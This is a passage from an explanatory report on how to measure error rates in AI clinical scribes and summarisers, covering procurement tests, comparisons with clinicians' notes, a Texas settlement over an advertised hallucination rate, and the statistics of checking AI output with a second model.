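An error rate applies to the version of the software that wrote the notes. Kaiser Permanente's *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* describes a ten-week pilot that the health system ran before it rolled out an AI scribe across eight regions. Such a pilot can catch problems before launch, but not those that a later update introduces.

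After an update, the clinic should draw new notes from the same groups, but small samples can miss modest changes. If the true rate rose from 4% to 8%, comparing simple random samples of 400 notes from before and after the update would show a statistically significant difference about two times in three. If it rose from 4% to 6%, the same comparison would show one only about a quarter of the time. Detecting the smaller rise four times in five would require about 1,900 notes in each sample.

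Running saved cases through both versions takes less work, because the patients stay the same and only the software changes. For automated tasks such as screening patients for transfer to another unit, Stanford similarly keeps a set of cases with clinicians' answers and reruns them whenever a model is updated or withdrawn. Saved cases become less representative as the clinic's patients change, so they can't replace new samples.

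Taylor and colleagues also suggest tracking how much doctors edit their drafts, which requires no reviewers. At UC Davis, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across doctors, and 14.9% of the notes with editing data had no edits. A sudden change in one doctor's editing could be a reason to review more of that doctor's notes, but the amount of editing can't provide an error rate, because an unedited note may be perfect or the doctor may not have read it.

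## Testing products before purchase: Ontario's two recordings and the US veterans' five cases

A clinic can audit an AI scribe's notes about its own patients only after it starts using the scribe. Before purchase, a buyer can give every vendor the same recordings and compare the notes. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, did this with two recordings, and evaluators found errors in notes from all 20 approved vendors. The US Veterans Health Administration used five recordings and also had clinicians write notes from them, which scored higher than the AI scribes' notes in every case.

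### Shares of vendors and shares of notes

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes the Canadian test. Each vendor ran its scribe on the same two simulated consultations and submitted the notes. Medical professionals from two provincial health organisations checked whether the notes were accurate and complete. The auditors later used the evaluators' comments to count the vendors whose notes had errors, so the counts leave out any error that nobody commented on.

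The auditors' percentages are shares of vendors. If each vendor submitted one note per recording, there were 40 notes, and the last column shows how many of those 40 could have contained each error.

| Error | Vendors | Notes, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 9 (45%) | 9 to 18 (22.5% to 45%) |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 (60%) | 12 to 24 (30% to 60%) |
| Key mental-health details missing in at least one test | 17 (85%) | 23 (57.5%) |
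| Key mental-health details missing in both tests | 6 (30%) | 12 of those 23 |

Some of the hallucinations were additions to the treatment plan, such as a referral for therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Others were false findings, such as "no masses found" when nobody in the recordings had discussed masses. That entry could reassure a later doctor about a lump that nobody had looked for.

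Seventeen of the 20 vendors (85%) missed key mental health details in at least one of the two tests, and six (30%) missed them in both. The auditors' text gives both figures, but their diagram of the main types of error shows only "6 of 20" for incomplete information. A reader who sees only the diagram would conclude that omissions were the least common problem, but they were the most common if every vendor that missed details in at least one test is counted.

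Neither figure is a share of notes. Six vendors missed details in both of their notes and 11 in one, so 23 of the 40 notes (57.5%) had missing details. If every vendor had the same 57.5% chance of missing details in each note, about 6.6 of the 20 would miss details in both notes and 3.6 in neither. The actual numbers were six and three, about what one would expect from 20 equally good scribes, so the results don't show that the six were the worst products.

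### How little two recordings can show

A vendor enters the hallucination count if either of its notes contains one. If each note has a 26% chance of a hallucination, and the two notes are independent, the chance that a vendor enters the count is

$$1-(1-0.26)^2 = 1-0.74^2 \approx 45\%$$

That matches the nine vendors out of 20. The share would rise with more recordings per vendor, even if the products stayed the same. With ten recordings, the same 26% chance per recording would put about 95% of vendors in the count. A share of vendors therefore means little unless the number of recordings is also given.

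The other 11 vendors had no reported hallucinations, but this is weak evidence that their products are safe. A scribe that hallucinates in half of its notes would still get through two recordings without one a quarter of the time. The exact upper bound comes from finding the error rate at which two clean notes would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^2 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-\sqrt{0.05} \approx 77.6\%$$

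A vendor with two clean notes could still have a true error rate of up to 77.6%, using a one-sided 95% confidence bound, or 84.2%, using the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval.

Testing 20 vendors does not solve this problem, because their products all processed the same two consultations. If one recording happened to contain a drug name that speech recognition software often mishears, many of the scribes would get it wrong. The test is useful to buyers because it shows that these products can make serious errors on ordinary material, but it can't show how often they would do so in Ontario's clinics or which product would make the fewest errors.

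### Accuracy was worth 4% of the score

Supply Ontario scored vendors out of 530 points, of which 20 (4%) were for the accuracy of the notes. A vendor's presence in Ontario, including local partnerships and the location of its headquarters, was worth 159 points (30%). The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

Vendors needed 371 points in total but had no minimum score for accuracy, so a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still win approval. The average approved vendor had 405 points and would have passed by 22 points even without the 12 it earned for accuracy.

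The vendors also produced their notes offline. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but no evaluator watched the software run. The Auditor General of Ontario warns that a vendor could have processed a recording several times or altered the result, though the audit doesn't report that any vendor did so.

Repeated runs could greatly change the results. Suppose a scribe has a 26% chance of a hallucination each time it writes a note, independently of earlier attempts. If the vendor makes three attempts at each recording and submits a clean note whenever it has one, the submitted note contains a hallucination only when all three attempts do, which has a 1.8% chance (0.26³). Over two recordings, the chance that the vendor is counted as having submitted a hallucination would fall from 45% to about 3.5%, with no change in the product that doctors would use.

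Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias greater weight, arguing that its mandatory and technical criteria together gave them enough weight. The mandatory criteria relied on vendors' own statements that their products complied. The agency agreed to set minimum scores in future purchases of AI systems, although its reply mentions them only as a way to emphasise security and privacy. It also agreed to consider live demonstrations.

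### Five cases with clinicians for comparison

Ontario's evaluators had no doctors' notes to compare with the AI notes, but the VHA study, by Ashok Reddy and colleagues, had notes written by clinicians. Actors played the patients in five primary-care visits, and 11 AI scribes wrote notes from the recordings. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 18 physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers also wrote notes from the recordings, and that 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. NEJM Clinician reports three clinicians and six raters per visit.

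The raters used a modified version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). They scored each note from 1 to 5 on ten items, including accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and freedom from hallucination, for a total of 10 to 50 points. Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026), a blog's copy of a news report, gives the average scores for all five cases.

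| Case | Difficulty in the recording | Clinicians' notes | AI notes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute low back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | Patient and clinician in masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse | None reported | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
| Pharmacy consultation | Patient with an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
| New patient with diabetes | Patient and clinician with accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |

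The gaps in the last two cases were not statistically significant. The average gap across the five cases is 8.6 points, but it falls to just under five without the noisy recording. A clinic with quiet rooms should give that recording's 23.5-point gap less weight than the others. Noise can't fully explain the gaps, though, because the heart failure case had a larger gap than either case with accents.

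The scores for each case are also averages over 11 products. An average of 20.3 could mean that every scribe handled the noise badly, or that seven scribes got the minimum of 10 points and the other four averaged 38, close to what clinicians scored in some other cases. A buyer would need to know which, but Federal Practitioner reports that contracts with the vendors prevented the team from interpreting results for individual products.

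The products may also be out of date. The study was part of a "technology sprint", a competition for vendors. Fierce Healthcare's *VA plans to roll out Abridge and Knowtex AI tech* reports that in 2023 the VA launched a competition with a track for AI scribes. If this was the same competition, the scribes could be two or three years older than the April 2026 article about them.

### Why a quality score is not an error rate

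Across all cases, the AI notes scored 0.9 points lower than the clinicians' notes for freedom from hallucination. This suggests that raters saw more inventions, or more serious ones, in the AI notes, but it doesn't show how many hallucinations there were or how many notes contained one. A rater could give a 3 for one dangerous invention or for several harmless ones.

The total score is even harder to interpret, because high marks for style can offset low marks for false content. A note that got the lowest mark for both accuracy and freedom from hallucination, and full marks for the other eight items, would score 42 points, more than the clinicians averaged in three of the five cases. If its errors included the wrong drug, a doctor would be better off with a badly organised note that had the right one.

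The same problem affects descriptions in words. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* tested six products used in Canadian primary care and found that all six wrote notes of "good to excellent" quality, yet omissions persisted.

Quality scores cover things that an error count misses, such as whether a colleague can quickly find the plan. In the VHA study, the largest deficits were in thoroughness (1.23 points), organisation (1.06) and usefulness (1.03), according to HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human-Generated Visit Notes* (2026). Organisation in particular has little to do with whether a note is true. A buyer could reasonably ask for both quality scores and an error count, with the errors listed separately by type and severity.

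### Hallucinations in 20% of physicians' notes

In the Suki study by Palm and colleagues, reviewers flagged hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the specialist physicians' notes. The physicians' rate is high enough to raise the question of what the reviewers counted as a hallucination.

The notes covered 97 real visits from October 2024, up to 20 in each of five specialties. One physician per specialty wrote the comparison notes from the same recording and transcript that the AI used. Two reviewers from the same field then assessed each note without knowing its origin.

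None of the physicians had taken part in the visits they wrote up, so the 20% can't come from things they knew but nobody said aloud. They may have misheard something, filled a gap from habit, or made an inference that the reviewer did not accept. The published results don't separate these causes.

The human figure still helps in interpreting the AI figure. Suppose that the physicians' notes contained no real hallucinations, so that reviewers wrongly flagged 20% of sound notes. If they were just as strict with the AI notes and missed no real hallucinations, the true AI rate t would satisfy

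$$0.20 + 0.80\,t = 0.31 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \approx 14\%$$

If the reviewers raised no false alarms, the AI rate would be the full 31%. A study without human notes would have reported 31% and given readers no reason to consider the lower figure.

It is also unclear whether the percentages are shares of notes or of reviews. There were 97 notes of each kind but 194 reviews. A simple comparison of 20% and 31% gives a p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large by chance) of about 0.01 for 194 reviews and about 0.07 for 97 notes. The first matches the value Palm and colleagues report, which suggests that the percentages are shares of reviews, although a test that accounted for the pairing of notes could give a different result. If they are shares of reviews, the evidence for a real difference is weaker than 0.01 implies, because two reviews of the same note are not independent.

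The visits were also not typical. To protect patients, staff kept only recordings without identifying information, and they excluded those with very poor sound, which left 126 of 930 visits. Visits in which nobody mentions a name, an employer or a home town are probably shorter and simpler than most. Only five physicians wrote all the comparison notes, so the 20% could have been quite different with another five.

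### The conditions under which people write notes

An Australian study shows how a doctor's note can contain true statements that count as hallucinations. Foo, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation*, had GPs hold four simulated consultations and type their own notes, while four commercial AI scribes produced notes from the audio. Three other GPs watched the videos and scored all 20 notes on the same 50-point scale as in the VHA study. The doctors' notes had the second-lowest score of the five sets for freedom from hallucination.

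Under the study's definition, everything in a note had to be verifiable from the transcript. One GP said only "let's get some blood tests done" but listed a liver function test in the note. Another note included a plan to discuss alcohol at the next visit, which nobody had mentioned during the consultation. Both entries were the doctors' own decisions, so they probably record the doctors' intentions accurately.

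The raters also disagreed about freedom from hallucination. Their agreement on this item was 0.30, and Foo and colleagues treat anything below 0.50 as poor. One rater gave the doctors' notes an average total of 27 points, and another gave the same notes 46.

Whether people or AI scribes write better notes seems to depend on how the people wrote theirs. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an outpatient clinic trial, 18 notes that clinicians wrote in their normal practice scored lower on average than AI notes for the same appointments.

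| Study | How people wrote their notes | Human score | AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VHA | From recordings | 38.4–43.8 of 50 | 20.3–38.7 of 50 |
| Palm and colleagues | From recordings and transcripts | 4.25 of 5 | 4.20 of 5 |
| Foo and colleagues | After or during their own consultations | 38 of 50 | 40–45 of 50 |
| *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* | In normal practice | 34.6 of 40 | 37.1 of 40 |

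People scored higher when they worked from a recording than when they wrote up their own consultations. This pattern is only suggestive, because the studies also used different products, cases and raters, and the Australian difference in total scores was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). But it is plausible, since a doctor who can replay a recording has more chance to catch a detail than one who is examining a patient and typing between questions.

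For a clinic deciding whether to buy a scribe, the more relevant comparison is with the notes its doctors write on a normal working day, but that comparison is incomplete if it uses uncorrected AI drafts. Taylor Anderson, who led the earlier test of five scribes, told Federal Practitioner that the VHA study did not examine the edited note that would go into the patient's record. In the outpatient trial, the AI notes scored higher than the clinicians' notes mainly for thoroughness and organisation, and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5).

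### What public bodies require

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* recommends that buyers clarify what evidence a supplier has on accuracy, including rates of errors and omissions as validated by users such as clinicians. The guidance gives 99.9% as an example of a target for system availability, but suggests no maximum error rate for notes.

NHS England also keeps a registry of suppliers, who certify themselves. They have to describe how they monitor their product's performance and provide evidence of its benefits in the NHS. NHS England checks only that submissions are complete and doesn't endorse any supplier. It accepted case studies or reports as evidence of benefit when it set up the registry, so a case study about time saved could have qualified without including an error rate.

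The Ontario auditors cited the UK as an example because NHS England had told hospitals in April 2025 to use only scribes registered as medical devices. That rule no longer covers every scribe. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published new guidance on 29 July 2026. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospitals that the MHRA's chief executive also signed, explains that some products are not medical devices if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Products intended to support diagnosis or treatment still count as medical devices.

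The MHRA leaves buyers to do much of the assessment of scribes that fall outside the medical device rules. It recommends that users "carefully consider what information and practices are needed" for safe deployment, according to HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026). The UK's Royal College of Physicians objects that this puts the responsibility on individual clinicians and hospitals. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates also complain that doctors must now judge the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess.

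The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found in July 2026 that few independent studies had evaluated these tools' accuracy. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) concludes that policymakers need more information about performance before they can decide how much oversight is appropriate.

The GAO also points out that some scribes don't keep recordings or transcripts. Deleting them reduces the risk of a privacy breach but leaves a hospital with nothing to check its notes against. NHS England advises hospitals to secure contractual rights to monitor performance, including when the supplier updates its AI model. To measure an error rate, a hospital would also need the right to keep a sample of recordings, with patients' consent, until reviewers had checked the notes.

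## A claim of fewer than one severe error in 100,000: Texas and Pieces Technologies

A hospital with no test results of its own must rely on the vendor's figures. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the figure was probably wrong, which Pieces denied. The two sides signed an agreement that requires Pieces to explain any such figure it advertises but doesn't settle whether this one was accurate.

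### How the advertised rate fell a hundredfold

The software drafts a running summary of each patient's condition, which doctors, nurses and case managers use when they hand over patients or plan discharges. In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that it had produced more than a million summaries for over 72,000 patients within seven months, with a severe hallucination rate below 0.1%. It also cited studies that found serious factual errors in up to 10% of patient records. The comparison favors the software, because a record can hold years of notes and so has far more chances to contain an error than one summary.

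Three months and another million summaries later, the advertised rate was below 0.001%, according to Dallas Innovates' *Irving’s Pieces Technologies Launches ‘Sculpted AI’ for Health Systems*. Pieces Technologies called this rate "observed" in its own announcement, *Pieces Pioneers "Sculpted AI" for Health Systems using Amazon Bedrock* (2023), and said it audited severe hallucinations through its own SafeRead program.

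Neither announcement explains the hundredfold fall or defines "severe". The product may have improved, or the company may have changed what it counted. The November figure may also be a mistake. The August headline gave the rate as ".001", meaning 0.1%, and adding a percent sign to that number produces the November figure.

The company's website later listed a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, according to Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024). The two figures are the same number, though a hospital could easily take them for separate results.

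Others then dropped the word "severe". D Magazine reported the August figure as the share of summaries with errors of any kind, and the attorney general's press release called the later figure an "error rate". But a severe hallucination rate leaves out milder hallucinations and all omissions. In the CREOLA study, major omissions were more than three times as common as major hallucinations.

### The agreement with Texas

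Paxton's office investigated Pieces under the state's consumer protection act. In its press release about the settlement, the Office of the Texas Attorney General (2024) said the advertised metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals, including at least four major ones in Texas. The press release contains no error rate of its own and no explanation of how investigators reached that conclusion. They may have found a higher rate, or they may only have found too little evidence for the advertised one.

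A Pieces spokesperson told the trade news site Healthcare Dive that the investigation had included an interview and extensive documents on the company's risk classification system, evidence and calculations. The attorney general's office did not answer the site's questions about its methods.

Pieces replied that the press release misrepresented the agreement. In a statement printed in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company said the agreement concerned only how Pieces reported hallucination rates and did not mention the safety of its products. Pieces also said it had spent several years building a scale for the severity of hallucinations in summaries of hospital records because no industry-wide scale existed.

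Under the agreement, Pieces must:

- disclose what a metric means and how it calculated the metric, if it uses the metric in advertising
- make no false, misleading or unsubstantiated claims about its products' accuracy
- tell current and future customers in writing about harmful uses of its products that it knows of or could reasonably know of
- tell its directors and employees about the agreement, and submit to compliance monitoring.

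Pieces paid no penalty. The agreement lasts five years, although the company could ask to end it after one. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* explains that a breach would count as prima facie evidence that Pieces had violated the consumer protection act. A court would then presume a violation unless the company rebutted it. The act allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024).

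Pieces must explain a metric only if it advertises one. The company could therefore comply by publishing no error rate, which would leave hospitals with less information than before. A hospital that wants the definition and calculation regardless would have to ask for them in its contract.

Law360 describes the case as the first settlement of its kind by a state attorney general over generative AI, but the legal basis was not new. The US Federal Trade Commission had warned in 2023 that claims about AI products could be deceptive if they lacked scientific support, and Massachusetts had issued a similar warning five months before the Texas agreement. Smarter Technologies, which sells automation software to hospitals, announced in September 2025 that it had bought Pieces (SmarterDx, 2025).

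### Why the claim needs 300,000 summaries

Suppose a share p of all summaries contain a severe error, and reviewers check n summaries drawn at random. If the summaries are independent, the chance that the reviewers find no severe error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

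$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It approximates the calculation used earlier for Ontario's vendors and works well for about 30 or more outputs. For 30 clean outputs it gives 10%, close to the exact bound of 9.5%. For Ontario's two notes it would give 150%, which is impossible. For 100 clean notes it gives 3%, a little below the Wilson limit of 3.7%, mainly because the Wilson interval is two-sided and allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

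To support a rate below one in 100,000, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. Checking 100,000 is not enough, because even if the true rate were exactly one in 100,000, a sample of that size would contain no severe errors 37% of the time. Supporting the August claim of less than 0.1% would have required only 3,000 clean summaries.

A single error raises the bound considerably. The calculation now has to find the rate at which the chance of seeing no more than one error is 5%. If λ = np is the expected number of errors in the sample, then

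$$e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda) = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda \approx 4.74$$

so the bound is 4.74/n instead of 3/n. With one error in 300,000 summaries, the upper bound is 1.6 per 100,000, and the advertised claim fails.

| Severe errors found | Upper bound | Summaries needed to support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.51/n | 1,051,000 |

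The company should choose the sample size before it starts checking summaries. If it checks 300,000, finds one error and then extends the sample to 474,000, it gives a bad product a second chance to pass, and the probability of wrongly supporting the claim rises from 5% to as much as 7.6%.

A product can fail the test even if its true rate of severe errors is below the advertised limit. If the true rate were one in 200,000, half the limit, a sample of 300,000 would contain no severe errors only 22% of the time. A company that expects its rate to be close to the limit therefore needs a much larger sample.

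Few companies could afford to have people check 300,000 summaries. In a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Mendel, which makes detection software, a trained clinician took an average of 92 minutes to label one AI-generated summary, according to Clinical Trials Arena. At that speed, checking them all would take 460,000 hours, or a year's work for about 255 clinicians. Checking only for severe errors should be faster, but even at five minutes per summary it would take 25,000 hours.

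The calculation also assumes that summaries are independent, but Pieces had written about 14 for each patient by August 2023. If the software wrongly recorded that a patient had diabetes, the mistake could appear in several of that patient's summaries. In the extreme case, where every summary for a patient repeats the same error, the effective sample size is the number of patients. If the summaries for all 72,000 patients contained no severe errors, the upper bound would then be about four per 100,000.

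### Reviewing only what software flags

Pieces used a method that requires less human review. Its spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company's system picks summaries at random and that a second AI model checks them against the patient's medical records, flagging any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews the flagged summaries and corrects any severe hallucinations.

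Software can screen very large samples. TORTUS, the company behind the CREOLA study, reports in its *MHRA AI Airlock Phase 2 Report* that it ran its own detection software over more than 500,000 consultations. If the software flagged 1% of 300,000 summaries, physicians would have to read only 3,000.

The weakness is that physicians never see the errors the software misses. Let s be the share of severe errors that the software flags. If physicians confirm no severe error among the flagged summaries, the rule of three limits only the rate of errors that the software can catch, which is p × s. The bound on the full rate is therefore

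$$p \approx \frac{3}{n\,s}$$

| Share of severe errors flagged | Upper bound after 300,000 screened | Summaries to screen to support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 per 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 50% | 2 per 100,000 | 600,000 |
| 10% | 10 per 100,000 | 3,000,000 |

Software that misses half of all severe errors can still support the claim if the company knows this and screens twice as many summaries. The spokesperson did not say how many errors the software misses, or whether anyone checks the summaries it doesn't flag.

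Physicians could also read a random sample of the unflagged summaries to check for missed errors. Suppose they read 3,000 of the 297,000 and find no severe error. The upper bound for the unflagged summaries is then 0.1%, a hundred times the advertised rate, and almost 300 of them could still contain a severe error. To bring the bound down to one in 100,000, physicians would have to read about 300,000 unflagged summaries, so the software would not have spared them any reading.

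The smaller sample is still worth reading because it can expose a serious fault in the software. If one in 500 unflagged summaries contained a severe error, a sample of 3,000 would almost certainly include at least one such summary.

A company can estimate s with less work by running the software on summaries known to contain severe errors. If the software flags 80 out of 100, the Wilson interval for s starts at 71%, and the company would need to screen about 420,000 summaries with no confirmed error. Because this calculation relies on two uncertain estimates, the overall confidence is slightly below 95%. The known errors must also resemble those in real use. Testing the software on errors it found earlier, or on planted errors that are easy to spot, would overestimate s. Physicians can also dismiss a genuine error that the software has flagged, which lowers s further.

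It is also unclear whether Pieces counted the errors that its physicians corrected. If it left them out, the result would be the rate of errors remaining in the reviewed summaries after correction, and would not apply to the many summaries that no physician had checked.

### What counts as severe

A company can also lower its severe error rate by defining "severe" more narrowly. Suppose 2,000 out of 100,000 summaries contain a hallucination. The same summaries could produce any of these rates:

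| Definition of a severe hallucination | Summaries | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| It could change diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it | 800 | 0.8% |
| It would probably cause lasting injury or death if nobody corrected it | 40 | 0.04% |
| It did cause lasting injury or death | 0 | 0% |

A false statement that a patient takes methadone could meet the first definition but not the second. The doctors at UC Davis rated that error 3 out of 5 for harm, one point below the cutoff for significant harm. The third definition also depends on how well staff check the summaries, because an error that a nurse catches in time is not counted.

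The CREOLA reviewers, who used a test like the first one, found 84 major hallucinated sentences in 450 notes, or about one for every five notes. That is nearly 19,000 times the rate Pieces advertised. The products and tasks were different, but better software seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The gap is easier to explain if Pieces defined severe errors more narrowly, searched for them less thoroughly, or both.

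Pieces was right that hospitals had no common scale, but that made publishing its own more important. Researchers have since proposed other scales. Bednarczyk (2026) adapted a method from safety engineering to AI-written clinical summaries, with a panel of eight experts who listed ways a summary can fail. The method accounts for how often each failure occurs, how serious it is and how easy it is to detect.

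A vendor could disclose its definition and method in a few lines, as in this invented example:

> We drew 600,000 summaries at random from all those our software wrote between January and June. Detection software flagged 6,000, and physicians reviewed every one. They found no hallucination that could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. In a separate test, the detection software flagged 50 of 100 known errors of this kind.

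A hospital could check the vendor's claim with these numbers. The Wilson interval for 50 out of 100 starts at 40%, so the upper bound on the severe error rate is 3/(600,000 × 0.40), or about 1.2 per 100,000. Even this much evidence would not quite support the rate Pieces advertised, which was fewer than one per 100,000.

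## Using a second AI model to find errors: an audit of cardiology answers

Pieces used a second AI model to select which summaries its physicians would read. Some published error rates rely even more heavily on a machine checker, because everything it flags is counted as an error and everything it accepts is counted as correct. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) tested both assumptions in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. Fewer than half of the claims their checker flagged were real errors, and it seems to have missed more errors than it caught.

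### Four versions of one system

The team prepared 160 questions on four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology, 100 of them about patients from published case reports. GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, split each answer into single claims, compared each claim with five passages from the guidelines, and marked it as supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then had up to three attempts to rewrite the refuted claims.

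The four versions of the system differed only in how they searched for passages.

| What the version searched | Claims flagged as refuted | True errors |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tables and sections | 141 | 63 (44.7%) |
| Smaller pieces, such as single recommendations | 154 | 72 (46.8%) |
| Smaller pieces from the relevant guideline only | 157 | 71 (45.2%) |
| Smaller pieces from the relevant section only | 154 | 78 (50.6%) |

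All four versions checked the same initial answers. The team ran the process three times, with new answers each time, for a total of 1,920 checks. The last version did best, but it required knowing in advance which section of the guideline each question came from. The study cost about $52 in model fees, which helps explain why machine checking is popular.

### What the 606 flags contained

The team then reviewed all 606 flags by hand. Because the same claim could appear in several versions and runs, they also counted distinct claims.

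| Group | Meaning | Flags | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hallucination | The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 59 |
| Checker mistake | The claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 75 |
| Other source | Another source backs the claim, and the guideline does not directly contradict it | 50 | 18 |
| Other version | The claim follows a different edition of the guideline | 37 | 8 |
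| Total | | 606 | 160 |

True errors make up 46.9% of the flags but only 36.9% of the distinct claims, because the system flagged the average true error more often than the average false alarm.

Whether the last two groups are errors depends on the review standard. A claim backed by another source may be medically sound even though the guideline doesn't contain it. A claim from a superseded edition is more worrying, because a doctor who follows it could give outdated treatment. If those 37 flags count as errors, the true share rises to 53%.

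The share could be too low for another reason. A practising internist reviewed every claim the team had provisionally labelled a true hallucination, and moved three of the 62 to "other source". Masimov and colleagues describe no such review of the claims labelled as checker mistakes. GPT-5.4, acting as a second checker, also refuted 113 of those 235 claims. Two models can easily make the same mistake, but if all 113 were real errors, the true share would be about 66%.

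### Agreement between versions

When all four versions flagged a claim, it was a true error 56.4% of the time (31 of 55), compared with 26% (13 of 50) when only one did. The Wilson intervals, 43–69% and 16–40%, don't overlap, so agreement between versions is a useful signal, though a weak one. Nearly half of the unanimous flags were not true errors, probably because all four versions used the same checking model and could repeat its misreadings.

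### Mostly altered details

Of the 59 true errors, 25 were wrong numbers, such as an incorrect threshold or dose. Another 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, for example by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". These altered details are hard to spot because the rest of the sentence is right. Only six errors cited a part of the guideline for something it does not contain.

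The checker's design may exaggerate this pattern, because it flagged only claims that a passage contradicted. If GPT-5.4 invented something that no passage mentioned, the correct verdict was "unverifiable", and the claim stayed in the answer. The audit could therefore find altered details much more easily than pure inventions.

### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

Three rates describe how well a checker works:

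- Sensitivity is the share of real errors that it flags.
- Specificity is the share of sound claims that it accepts.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors.

The 606 flags are enough to calculate precision, but sensitivity also requires an estimate of the errors that the checker accepted. The internist therefore reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts. Two of the 89 randomly chosen claims were wrong, as were three of the 11 that the second checker had disputed. Weighting the two groups by their share of all accepted claims gives an error rate of 3.2% (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%). Masimov and colleagues apply this rate to all 14,274 accepted claims and estimate that the checker missed about 452 errors.

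| | Real errors | Other claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 284 | 322 | 606 |
| Accepted | about 452 | about 13,822 | 14,274 |
| Total | about 736 | about 14,144 | 14,880 |

On these figures, sensitivity is 284/736, or 39%, specificity is 13,822/14,144, or 98%, and precision is 47%. Precision is low despite the high specificity because sound claims outnumber errors by about 19 to one, so even a 2% false alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct flags. The sensitivity figure is very uncertain and could be from 23% to 75% across the interval for missed errors.

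Masimov and colleagues warn that trusting the checker would overstate the number of detected hallucinations about twofold, which is true of the claims it flagged. But the share of claims it flagged, 4.1%, is close to the overall error rate of 4.9% that the table implies. The two rates are close because the false alarms and missed errors roughly cancel out, which might not happen with another model or set of questions.

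The study's most favourable result, that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, leaves out errors that the checker had accepted. Most of these would have stayed in the answers because the system rewrites only refuted claims. If each of the estimated 452 missed errors were in a different answer, they would affect nearly a quarter of the 1,920 final answers. GPT-5.4 also introduced errors when it rewrote claims that the checker had wrongly refuted, turning 15 of the 75 from correct to incorrect.

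### Correcting a raw rate

If sensitivity and specificity are known, they can turn a checker's flagged rate into an estimate of the true error rate. Flags come from two sources, real errors that the checker catches and sound claims that it flags by mistake. If r is the true error rate,

$$\text{flagged rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times r + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-r)$$

Solving for r gives

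$$r = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

The formula dates from 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt it to machine checkers and add a confidence interval. Suppose a checker flags 10% of claims, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The estimate is

$$r = \frac{0.10 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.05}{0.75} \approx 6.7\%$$

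Out of 1,000 claims, 67 would be wrong, and the checker would flag about 53 of them. It would also flag about 47 of the 933 correct claims, bringing the total flagged to 100.

The correction is unstable when errors are rare, because most flags are then false alarms and the estimate depends on subtracting exactly the right number of them. The next table keeps sensitivity at 80% and varies specificity by one percentage point in each direction.

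| Flagged rate | Estimate at 94% specificity | At 95% | At 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% |
| 10% | 5.4% | 6.7% | 7.9% |
| 6% | 0% | 1.3% | 2.6% |

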